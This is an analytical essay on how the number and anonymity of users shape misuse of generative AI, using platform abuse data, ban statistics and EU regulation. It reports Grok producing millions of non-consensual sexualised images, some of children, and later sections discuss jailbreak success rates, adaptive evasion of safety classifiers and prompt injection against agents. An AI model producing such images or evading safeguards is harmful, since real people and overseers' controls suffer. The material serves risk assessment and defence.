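# How the number and anonymity of users change the misuse risks of generative AI models

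## What a misuse threat model contains, and where user numbers and identity enter it

Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio or code when a user asks for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines them as models that learn patterns from existing data and produce outputs that reflect those patterns. Most people use these models through a chat website or an app, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Companies often connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one program use another. A model that can draft a business letter can also draft a fraudulent one, so a provider that opens its model to the public also gives fraudsters access to it.

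Misuse means deliberate use of a model for a harmful purpose that its provider forbids. The term excludes honest mistakes and any slow influence that a biased chatbot may have on innocent users. A safeguard is anything that stops or limits misuse. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) expect leading AI companies to train models to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, ban repeat offenders, report the worst to the police, pay people who report vulnerabilities, and patch those vulnerabilities daily. They also expect companies to run know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's legal identity, usually from official documents. An evasion is an attempt at misuse that gets past the safeguards, and a reusable evasion is one that other people can repeat once somebody shares it.

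A threat model describes who might attack a system, with what means and aims, how often, and with what result. Clymer and colleagues based theirs on a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on a plan for large-scale harm. The choice of attacker matters because safeguards that discourage such a novice might barely slow a government agency.

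Filling in the "who" and "how often" of a threat model requires knowing who can use the system. In an open consumer deployment, which anyone can join with little or no proof of identity, the attacker could be anyone on the internet. A verified enterprise deployment admits only organisations and named staff whose identity the provider has checked, so there are far fewer potential attackers. AI companies have published figures on abuse for only a few years, so much of the evidence on the effects of this difference comes from user-content platforms such as social networks, video sites and wikis.

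### What depends on the model and what on its users

In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI proposed a simple way to judge how likely people are to use a given system for a given malicious purpose. They break the problem into plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is whether X can do Y at all, even once. Developers mostly find out by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers before release. Performance is how well X does Y, including how reliably, how cheaply, and how much better than the tools an attacker already has. If a search engine gives the same instructions, the model adds little. Researchers measure performance with benchmarks and experiments. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written either by people or by a language model.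 The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. That figure would not depend on how many people could use the model.

Observed use is what people do with X in practice, so it depends heavily on who the users are and how many there are. Goldstein and Sastry break it down into application, actor and frequency. Testers may worry that terrorists will ask a chatbot for a new chemical weapon, then discover that terrorists ask it for help with planning and logistics, or that the people asking about chemistry work for a state. Dozens of groups asking routinely also pose a very different risk from one person asking once. The likelihood of malicious use, they write, depends on the model and on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions, which are hard to find out. Experts have guessed badly before. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption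 code would let the Soviets into American networks, but the people who misused encryption were criminals hiding from the police.

However, the model and its users are not entirely separate factors, because the number of users affects what anyone can learn even at the plausibility stage. A company that red-teams at small scale may conclude that its system cannot do Y, and the public may later prove it wrong. Finding a hidden ability takes a great deal of trial and error, and a service with millions of users has more people trying things than a company could ever hire. Observed use is also an incomplete guide to misuse. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that attackers try to stay hidden, and that the ones a provider catches may not resemble the rest.

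### The range of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. This scale orders systems by how the developer releases them. When assessing misuse, it also helps to order them by what a new user must provide to get access and by what the provider can do afterwards.

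| Form of access | What a new user typically provides | What the provider can typically do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| No login | Nothing | Block a session or an internet address |
| Free account | An email address or phone number | Ban the account |
| Paid account | A means of payment as well | Ban the account and refuse the card |
| Developer key | An account and a means of payment, sometimes an identity document | Cut off the key, and with it every user of the developer's app |
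| Checked organisation | Company records and a list of named staff | Suspend one person, complain to the employer, end the contract |
| Hand-picked partner | A relationship with the provider | All of that, with close supervision |
| Downloadable weights | Little or nothing | Almost nothing once the file has left |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer. In every other row the model stays on computers that the provider or its partners control. Shevlane calls this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as letting the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and withdraw access.

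Real services do not fit neatly into single rows. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a Verified Organization status for developers who want its most advanced models. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, applicants need a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe, speaking to IT Brew for *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), compared the process to the know-your-customer rules for cryptocurrency. It still falls well short of a verified enterprise deployment, because one person's ID is enough to verify an entire organisation.

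How open a model is and how many people use it are separate matters. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published for anyone to download, took at least eight specialised chips. These cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, excluding the servers. Far more people could use a closed model through a chat window. Smaller downloadable models can run on a laptop or phone, where nobody monitors their use. Solaiman and colleagues argue that wider reach brings in more people who benefit and more potential attackers, and changes how well a provider can monitor use and intervene.

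### Anonymous to whom?

With anonymous use, the provider has nothing lasting that connects one visit to the next. With pseudonymous use, it has a stable handle, such as an email address and a history of requests, but no legal name. With verified use, somebody has checked the legal name. Most free accounts are pseudonymous, although people tend to call them anonymous. The difference matters because a provider can ban a pseudonym. How effective the ban is depends on the account price, which is the money or effort an attacker needs to get one more working account, and on linking, which is the provider's ability to recognise that several accounts or sessions belong to the same person or group. Verification raises the account price and makes linking easier. It does not guarantee that the person using the account is the person who was verified, because someone else may have taken over a legitimate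 customer's account or access key (account hijacking).

A user may also be known to the provider but not to other users, or the reverse. A social network may hold the phone number and payment card of someone whose readers know only a nickname. The regulars on a small wiki may all know a contributor whose identity documents the site's owner has never seen. Research on real names online often concerns the names that other users can see. A chatbot conversation usually includes no other users, so shame and concern for reputation restrain people less, and findings from comment sections only partly apply. An enterprise deployment also involves the employer, who can read logs and dismiss people.

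Apps built on another company's model add a layer between the user and the model's provider. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, such as a username or email address hashed into a code that does not reveal the original. For visitors who have not logged in, developers can send a session number instead. If a bank ran its assistant this way, a customer would be verified to the bank, pseudonymous to OpenAI and invisible to other customers. The identifiers are optional, and without them OpenAI may be able to identify only the bank.

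### A formula for the number of successful attackers

The pieces fit into a short formula:

**expected successful attackers = N × m × P**

N is the number of users, and m is the share of them who attempt misuse. P is the chance that a given attacker succeeds at least once across all their attempts and accounts. P depends on s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and d, the chance that a single attempt gets the account banned.

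Two invented deployments illustrate the formula. The open service has 100 million accounts, each requiring only an email address. The verified service has 10,000 named users at 200 organisations, and the provider has checked both the users and the organisations. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that on both services one user in 10,000 attempts misuse and one attacker in ten succeeds. On average, the open service then has 10,000 attackers, of whom 1,000 succeed. The verified service has an average of one attacker and 0.1 successes, so the chance that anyone succeeds is slightly less than one in ten. The verified service would have 1,000 successful attackers only if one in ten of its users were one.

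All of that gap comes from N, because the example holds m and P equal. There is no reason to think they are equal, and both size and anonymity could move them:

- **N:** A bigger service has a larger N by definition, and dropping identity checks enlarges it further by letting in people who could not or would not pass one.
- **m:** Growth could push the share of attackers up or down, depending on how the newcomers differ from the early users, while anonymity could raise it by removing the fear of consequences and by attracting people who already mean harm.
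- **P:** A larger crowd could raise everyone's chance of success by finding and sharing reusable evasions, though it also gives the provider more attempts to learn from, and anonymity could raise that chance by letting banned attackers return.

N is hard to measure because the formula needs the number of people, while providers count accounts. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares several proxies. It finds that registered users are a fairly good proxy for people. Internet addresses, used where a service has no login, are noisier because one person may use several. Counting API customers can greatly understate the number of people, because a single customer may run an app with a huge audience. A provider's count can also overstate the number of attackers, since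 one attacker with forty accounts is counted forty times.

The formula also counts successful attackers without measuring the harm they do. A thousand people who get a chatbot to write a rude poem matter less than one competent group that gets help with an attack on a hospital, so the skill and aims of the most capable attackers need separate treatment. The expected number can also hide how clustered the successes are. If one reusable evasion spreads, P jumps for everyone who hears of it on the same day. An average of ten successful attackers a month could mean ten every month, or none for most of a year and then more than a hundred at once.

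### Reach as a risk factor in EU law

European lawmakers already treat the number of users as a reason for closer supervision. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the European Commission must take into account when it decides whether a model belongs in that class. Most concern the model itself, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, but two concern its users. One is high impact on the internal market because of the model's reach, which the Commission is to presume once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne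 Clarke, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the wording of both criteria unchanged.

Annex XIII does not define "business user", so it is unclear whether the invented verified service would reach the threshold. It would be exactly at the threshold if all its staff were in the EU and each counted as a business user, but far below it if only the 200 organisations counted.

These criteria are weaker support for a link between reach and misuse than they first appear. Röttger and colleagues tie the risks of reach mainly to bias, which causes harm through ordinary use by millions of well-meaning people. They connect deliberate misuse more closely with a model's capabilities, and write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". Their argument concerns risks that exist only when a model is popular, so it does not rule out that popularity multiplies a danger created by the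 model's capabilities, which is the case N × m × P describes.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, has a simpler test, under which a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU qualifies for the strictest tier of rules. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in that tier as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The three services have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and risks to minors, elections and public security, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

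The user count behind the decision covers only ChatGPT's search function. That function has 159.1 million users in the EU, a fraction of all the people there who use the chatbot, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. If that reading is rejected, the new duties may apply only indirectly to conversations without web search, even though much misuse doesn't require a search.

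## How the number of abuse attempts grows with the number of users

The easiest forecast treats m, the share of users who attempt misuse, as a constant. A service that doubles its users then doubles its attackers. To count attempts instead of attackers, the formula needs one more quantity:

**attempts = N × m × average attempts per attacker**

If the share of users who attempt abuse (m) and the number of attempts per attacker stay constant, the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of users. A provider could then predict abuse on a large service by scaling up the number of attempts it saw on a small one.

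There are reasons to expect m to rise with the number of users. On a social network the other users are the targets, and a network of N people contains N × (N − 1) possible pairs of attacker and victim, so ten times the users makes about a hundred times the pairs. Attackers have limited time, so attempts won't grow that fast, but each attacker has a wider choice of victims. Fraud is also more profitable on a larger network. A scam that fools one person in 100,000 will probably catch nobody on a forum of 20,000 people, but on a network of a billion it could catch 10,000, enough to support a gang with staff. Organised groups therefore have more reason to arrive once a platform is big. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because its misusers mostly harm people outside the service, whose number doesn't depend on how many people use it.

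m could also fall. The first people to try a new tool often include unusually curious ones who enjoy finding its limits, while later arrivals mostly want help with a spreadsheet. Suppose that 5% of the first 10,000 users try to get a model to do something forbidden, and 0.1% of the next 990,000. m drops from 5% to about 0.15%, yet the number of attackers rises from 500 to 1,490. The provider could honestly announce that misuse per user had collapsed while it faced three times as many attackers.

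### Facebook's estimates since 2019

Facebook's user base grew by at least a quarter between early 2019 and the second quarter of 2025, but its estimated number of active fake accounts hardly changed. In early 2019, the company estimated that 5% of its monthly active accounts were fake, which MediaPost worked out as about 119 million of 2.38 billion. The estimate was again about 5% for the second quarter of 2020, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020). Meta put it at 3% for the first quarter of 2025 and 4% for the second. Social Media Today gives Meta's user base as more than 3 billion a month, so 4% is at least 120 million accounts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines fake accounts broadly, including both accounts created to break the rules and personal profiles set up for a business or a pet.

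That looks like a constant or slightly falling share. However, it counts only the fake accounts that survived long enough to be active, and the number that Facebook removes varies much more from quarter to quarter. *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months* (Youn, 2019) reported that Facebook disabled 1.2 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the next. The company blamed the increase on attackers who used automation to create accounts in bulk. In 2025 the count fell from 1 billion in the first quarter to 687 million in the second. The number of people on Facebook didn't rise by 80% or fall by 30% over those periods, so attempts to create fake accounts don't follow the number of users from quarter to quarter.

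The number of fake accounts removed is a better measure of abuse attempts than prevalence, the share of active accounts that are fake. Prevalence mostly misses accounts that are removed within minutes, and these make up most of the attempts. Facebook (2019) preferred prevalence because nobody sees such short-lived accounts, which is a reasonable argument when measuring harm to users. Removals still undercount attempts, because Meta also blocks millions of sign-ups a day before an account exists.

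Prevalence of forbidden content has the same weakness. It measures the share of views that go to such content, so it counts a post once for each view and misses posts that nobody sees. In 2019 Facebook estimated that graphic violence made up 25 of every 10,000 views, and nudity 11 to 14. Bullying and harassment made up eight or nine in the second quarter of 2022, according to Bickert's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022). Prevalence and removals can also move in opposite directions. The prevalence of hate speech fell to five views in 10,000 in the second quarter of 2021, its third fall in a row, while removals rose from 25.2 million to 31.5 million. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (2021) credits better automatic detection. Someone looking only at removals would have thought hate speech had risen by a quarter, and neither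 figure measures how many people tried to post it.

Facebook's record therefore supports the narrow claim that a platform that spends heavily on enforcement can grow without the visible share of abuse growing too. It provides little evidence about m. Future comparisons will be even harder because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company will start using AI tools to help measure prevalence.

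### Zoom in 2020

Facebook also grew too slowly in these years to be much of a test, whereas Zoom grew suddenly when the Covid-19 pandemic moved meetings and lessons online. The video-calling service reached more than 300 million daily participants, and intruders began joining calls to shout abuse or show obscene images, which became known as zoombombing. In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) searched Twitter and 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users often organise harassment, for posts from January to July 2020 that contained links or IDs for meetings on Zoom and nine similar services. Going through the posts by hand, they found 95 calls for other people to disrupt a meeting among 12,077 tweets, and 123 among 434 threads on 4chan.

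Fewer than 1% of the tweets were calls to attack, compared with 28% of the 4chan threads. The comparison is rough because a thread can hold a hundred posts, but it suggests that m depends heavily on where new users come from, so a million newcomers from one website could make far more abuse attempts than a million from another.

Insiders with legitimate access, often school or college students, posted 70% of the calls for attacks on online meetings on 4chan and 82% of those on Twitter. Online lessons were the target of 74% of the calls on 4chan and 59% on Twitter. So the pandemic changed the mix of Zoom's users as well as increasing their number. It brought in entire classes, including students who had a motive to disrupt the meeting and a valid password for it.

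The number of users alone can't explain why Zoom was the main target. Ling and colleagues list Webex, a Cisco product for businesses, with 324 million users, slightly more than Zoom, although the two companies may count users differently. Zoom's fame may have contributed, but so may its mix of individual and business customers and its popularity with schools.

The 70% and 82% are shares of public calls for help, which exclude attackers who found a meeting and disrupted it alone. Insiders may therefore have started a smaller share of actual disruptions. The totals also greatly understate the number of calls. The tweets came from a random 1% sample of Twitter, so the real number of calls there was probably closer to 10,000 than to 95.

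### How few people account for most of the abuse

The formula multiplies by the average number of attempts per attacker, but on social platforms that number varies enormously between attackers. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, studied raids on Reddit, a website where users run communities on particular subjects. Their data covered 36,000 communities from January 2014 to April 2017, with 1.8 billion comments by more than 100 million users. They collected 137,113 posts that linked to a discussion in another community, then checked whether members of the linking community had followed the link and joined in.

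Some members of the linking community would have commented even without the link, so Kumar and colleagues paired linked discussions with similar ones in the same target community at about the same time. Comments by members of the linking community rose 1.6-fold in the comparison discussions and 8.8-fold in the linked ones. The researchers counted any rise above 1.6-fold as a mobilisation. They then trained a classifier on human judgements to separate hostile posts from neutral ones, and it was 80% accurate. It identified 1,809 hostile mobilisations.

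Fewer than 1% of the linking communities started 74% of these raids, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. Out of 36,000 communities, that is at most 360 and 36. These figures are for communities, not individual accounts. Size probably explains part of the concentration, because a large community has more members who might start a raid. In the study, highly active members posted the links that set off the raids, while much less active members did most of the attacking.

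In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter between August and November 2020. They counted the voters' links to political stories on sites that pose as news outlets but lack normal editorial standards. Of the panel, 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of those links. Links to genuine political news were less concentrated, with 11,199 people (1.7%) posting 80% of them.

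This study found no evidence that many supersharers relied on automation, although earlier research had suggested they did. At most about 7% appeared to be bots. Their average age was 58, and three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, so sharing on this scale required persistence more than technical skill. The study could not establish who meant to mislead and who believed the stories, so it does not show whether the sharing was misuse. It also covered only registered voters on one platform.

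Averages over users are therefore misleading. The average member of the panel posted 0.01 fake-news links a day, while the average supersharer posted 2.8. Suppose a company tested a service on 300 people picked at random from this panel. In almost four out of ten such tests, the group would include no supersharers, and the company would underestimate the number of fake-news links per person by about 80%.

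Luck matters even more for rare kinds of misuse. The invented verified service, which averages one attacker, has a 37% chance of having none and an 8% chance of having three or more. Two identical services could have very different numbers of attackers in a year, and neither number would reveal much about m. This calculation also understates the variation, because it assumes that users decide independently, while raiders and fraud gangs arrive in groups.

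Abuse also follows user growth less closely when a few people commit most of it. Without 0.3% of its members, the Twitter panel would have posted a fifth as many fake-news links. Conversely, a few thousand very active abusers could multiply the abuse on a platform of a billion people without visibly changing its user numbers.

### What Anthropic's bans count

AI companies publish much less than Meta does, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has released a series of ban totals. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for January to June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, next update). The total then rose to 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, July update).

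An eightfold rise in bans over six months doesn't show that the number of misusers grew eightfold, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions as well as its usage policy. Someone can lose an account just for using Claude for homework in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's reports on 2024 and the first half of 2025 mentioned only the usage policy, so the earlier and later totals may not count the same things. But the wording was the same for the last two periods, so a change of definition doesn't obviously explain the biggest jump.

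Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the 11.4 million accounts were repeat sign-ups by people it had already banned. Some bans were mistakes, since Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them on appeal in the first half of 2026. The count also leaves out misusers whom Anthropic never caught.

Changes in detection can also affect the totals. Anthropic reports child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic described checking uploads only against hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that investigators already know. Its next update also mentioned classifiers. In the first half of 2026, 2,018 of its 15,079 reports came from a classifier for previously unknown material and might have been missed a year earlier.

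Better classifiers can't explain the whole increase, because hash matches alone led to 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 613 reported pieces of content a year earlier. Reports and pieces of content are different units, and Anthropic may have started checking more of its services, but the increase is large enough that more people were probably uploading such material. It is unknown whether a larger share of users did so.

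Anthropic doesn't publish a user total alongside its ban counts, so m might have risen, fallen or stayed the same while the bans multiplied. Bans had earlier dropped by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, while Anthropic's business was growing quickly, so they are not a reliable stand-in for the number of users.

### Grok on X, January 2026

The best-measured wave of AI misuse took place in public on X (formerly Twitter), where Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account. Users could mention that account under someone's photo, ask for a change, and get the altered picture as a public reply. In an earlier case on the same network, in 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist messages.

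Grok's image generation and editing features reached all X users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). More and more users asked it to undress people in photos. Interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

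There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% as sexualised, or about 3 million out of 4.6 million according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This estimate is higher partly because it included men and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

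Tools for making such images had existed for years but produced far fewer of them. Five leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour in early January, according to research cited by Fortune (2026). The lower estimate for Grok works out at about 8,300 an hour.

The episode is strong evidence against a constant rate of misuse. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many, and X did not gain six times as many users in nine days. Either a larger share of users joined in, each of them asked for more, or both. Every public reply also showed the feature to people who hadn't thought of using it. Users didn't need any skill, since simple, direct requests were enough, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

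Users also found their victims on X. For *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier study for the same Paris nonprofit, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly always to another person's post. A chatbot inside a social network therefore gains targets as the network grows, unlike a chatbot on its own website.

Participation seems to have been fairly broad. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users. Each user requested at least one, so the busiest 0.3% (about 25 people) can have produced at most 58% of the sample, compared with 80% for the Twitter supersharers. The comparison is rough because the sample was incomplete and included innocent requests. CIR's *Grok'd* found that prolific accounts still made a substantial share of the 1,625 abusive requests in a one-hour snapshot on 7 January, though it gives no percentage. More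 than half of those requests used similar or repeated wording, which suggests a good deal of copying.

On the night of 8 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to send image requests to Grok's account. According to DW, xAI said it wanted to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. CIR saw some sense in this, since billing details make people easier to trace and make it harder for them to return after a ban. But CNN (2026) found that an "edit image" button on X still worked for everyone, and that Grok's separate website still offered free image generation. CIR used the website without logging in.

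Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images from Grok's public account fell considerably. AI Forensics found that verified users had requested 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. People in minimal clothing appeared in about half of the images in late December and in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January.

The payment rule probably doesn't explain that second change. Cutting the number of users should reduce the number of images, but the proportion showing people in minimal clothing should stay near half unless paying users request different images or behave better when they can be traced. AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had added other safeguards. In mid-January X announced that it was blocking all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothes. Because the payment rule and this block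 came so close together, nobody can tell how much effect the payment rule had by itself.

The public data also leave out anything that moved elsewhere. Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with photos of themselves and one another after X announced its new restrictions. Reuters' account, published in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, often after a warning that the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. These tests measure how often an attempt succeeded, so they can't show how many people were still trying in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on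 the platform.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to win tens of millions of new users for Grok. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now speaks for the chatbot, blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool and says it tightened protections promptly. Its account is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that users had no safeguards to bypass.

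Grok's safety staffing also had not kept up with its number of users. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that describe a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The European Commission announced an investigation of X on 26 January 2026 and had not decided the case by early December, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

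## How attempts become successful evasions, and how evasions spread

A safeguard that stops almost every attempt will still fail eventually if enough people try to get past it. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and n attempts are independent of one another, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − s)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

**1 − (1 − s)^n**

Tests at Anthropic suggest how small s can be. The company paid outside testers to try to get Claude models to answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while classifiers screened the conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as a serious evasion if it got more than five of the answers, each in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Testers found 13 serious evasions in 695,000 attempts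 against the oldest of four systems, 2 in 226,000 and 5 in 569,000 against the next two, and 1 in 198,000 against the newest. The rates range from about 1 in 53,000 to 1 in 198,000, so 1 in 100,000 is a fair round figure for a strong safeguard against the most dangerous requests.

| Attempts (n) | Chance of at least one success at s = 1 in 100,000 | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
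| 1 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 10,000 |

If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% at about 69,000 attempts. A provider can reasonably hope that nobody gets through in a thousand attempts, but it should plan for about ten successes in a million. Small tests are also poor at distinguishing between low success rates. A company that makes 1,000 attempts on its own model and sees no success has learned little, because it would get the same result 37% of the time if the success rate were 1 in 1,000.

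Real attempts are rarely independent. If a million people send the same request and the safeguard treats every copy alike, they all succeed or all fail. The average number of successes is still ten, but the chance of any success falls from nearly 100% for independent attempts to 0.001%. A crowd of people trying their own ideas is closer to the independent case than a script that sends the same text repeatedly.

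Attackers also learn from failure, which raises s, their chance of success per attempt. Suppose that a group starts with a chance of 1 in 100,000, which doubles after every 1,000 attempts. After 7,000 attempts, it has a 72% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 7% if it had learned nothing. The provider can counter this by fixing weaknesses and by banning attackers before they have made many attempts, but bans only work if attackers can't move to another account.

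### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

A company usually has to decide whether to release a model after testing it on thousands of queries, but the public will send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate the risk at that larger scale from the results of the smaller test.

The method relies on language models generating text partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and harmful instructions once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query that works once in 10,000 tries and one that works once in a billion would both look harmless in almost any ordinary test.

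A service that receives n queries faces n elicitation probabilities, p₁ to pₙ. Worst-query risk is the largest of them, and it measures the most effective attack that anybody sends. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries gets the unwanted behaviour when each is sent once:

**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

If every query has the same probability s, this reduces to the repetition formula. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even though no single query worked reliably.

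The difficult part is that the most dangerous query in a million will probably be missing from a test of a thousand. Engineers have a similar problem when they estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels, and the solution comes from the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large random sample follow one of three families of curves, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel family, and converted each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If ψ now stands for the score that only one query in n exceeds, the Gumbel assumption makes the relationship a straight line for large n:

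**log(1/n) = aψ + b**

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to larger n. Each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to ψ, and so multiplies −log p by the same factor. In an invented example, the top query in 100 works once in 100 million tries (10⁻⁸) and the top query in 1,000 works once in 2.5 million (10⁻⁶·⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a fifth, so the line predicts that it will shrink by another fifth at 10,000 queries and again at 100,000. The top query in 100,000 should then work about once in 12,500 tries, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

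To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast risk from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, forecasts of worst-query risk were that close 72% of the time. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. Forecasts across all settings were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

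Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with freely written answers, the forecasts correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, when the best query would work on more than half of attempts.

The method's main weakness for predicting misuse is that the simulated attackers didn't adapt. The larger sample contained more queries from the same source, and none of them built on an earlier refusal. Real attackers move towards whatever seems to work, so a forecast based on their early attempts would probably be too low. Forecasts are also less reliable when a service starts admitting a different kind of user. A pilot with 1,000 vetted employees could support a forecast for 100,000 similar employees, but it would be much less useful for predicting misuse by 100,000 strangers.

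### Small and large crowds of human testers

Public competitions attract people who adapt their attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a private test for which Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal evasion, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. In February 2025, it opened a later system to anyone for a week and reported the results in a blog post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

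Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, tested AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the competition Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a follow-up at the end of 2025 on attackers who plant instructions in material that an agent will read. These attackers don't need an account on the service, so checking its users' identities would not stop them.

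| Test | Participants | Effort | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test of Claude | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | 0 | One method that answered all ten weapons questions |
| Public challenge on Claude | 339 | Over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | 4, of which 1 universal | Answers to all eight weapons questions |
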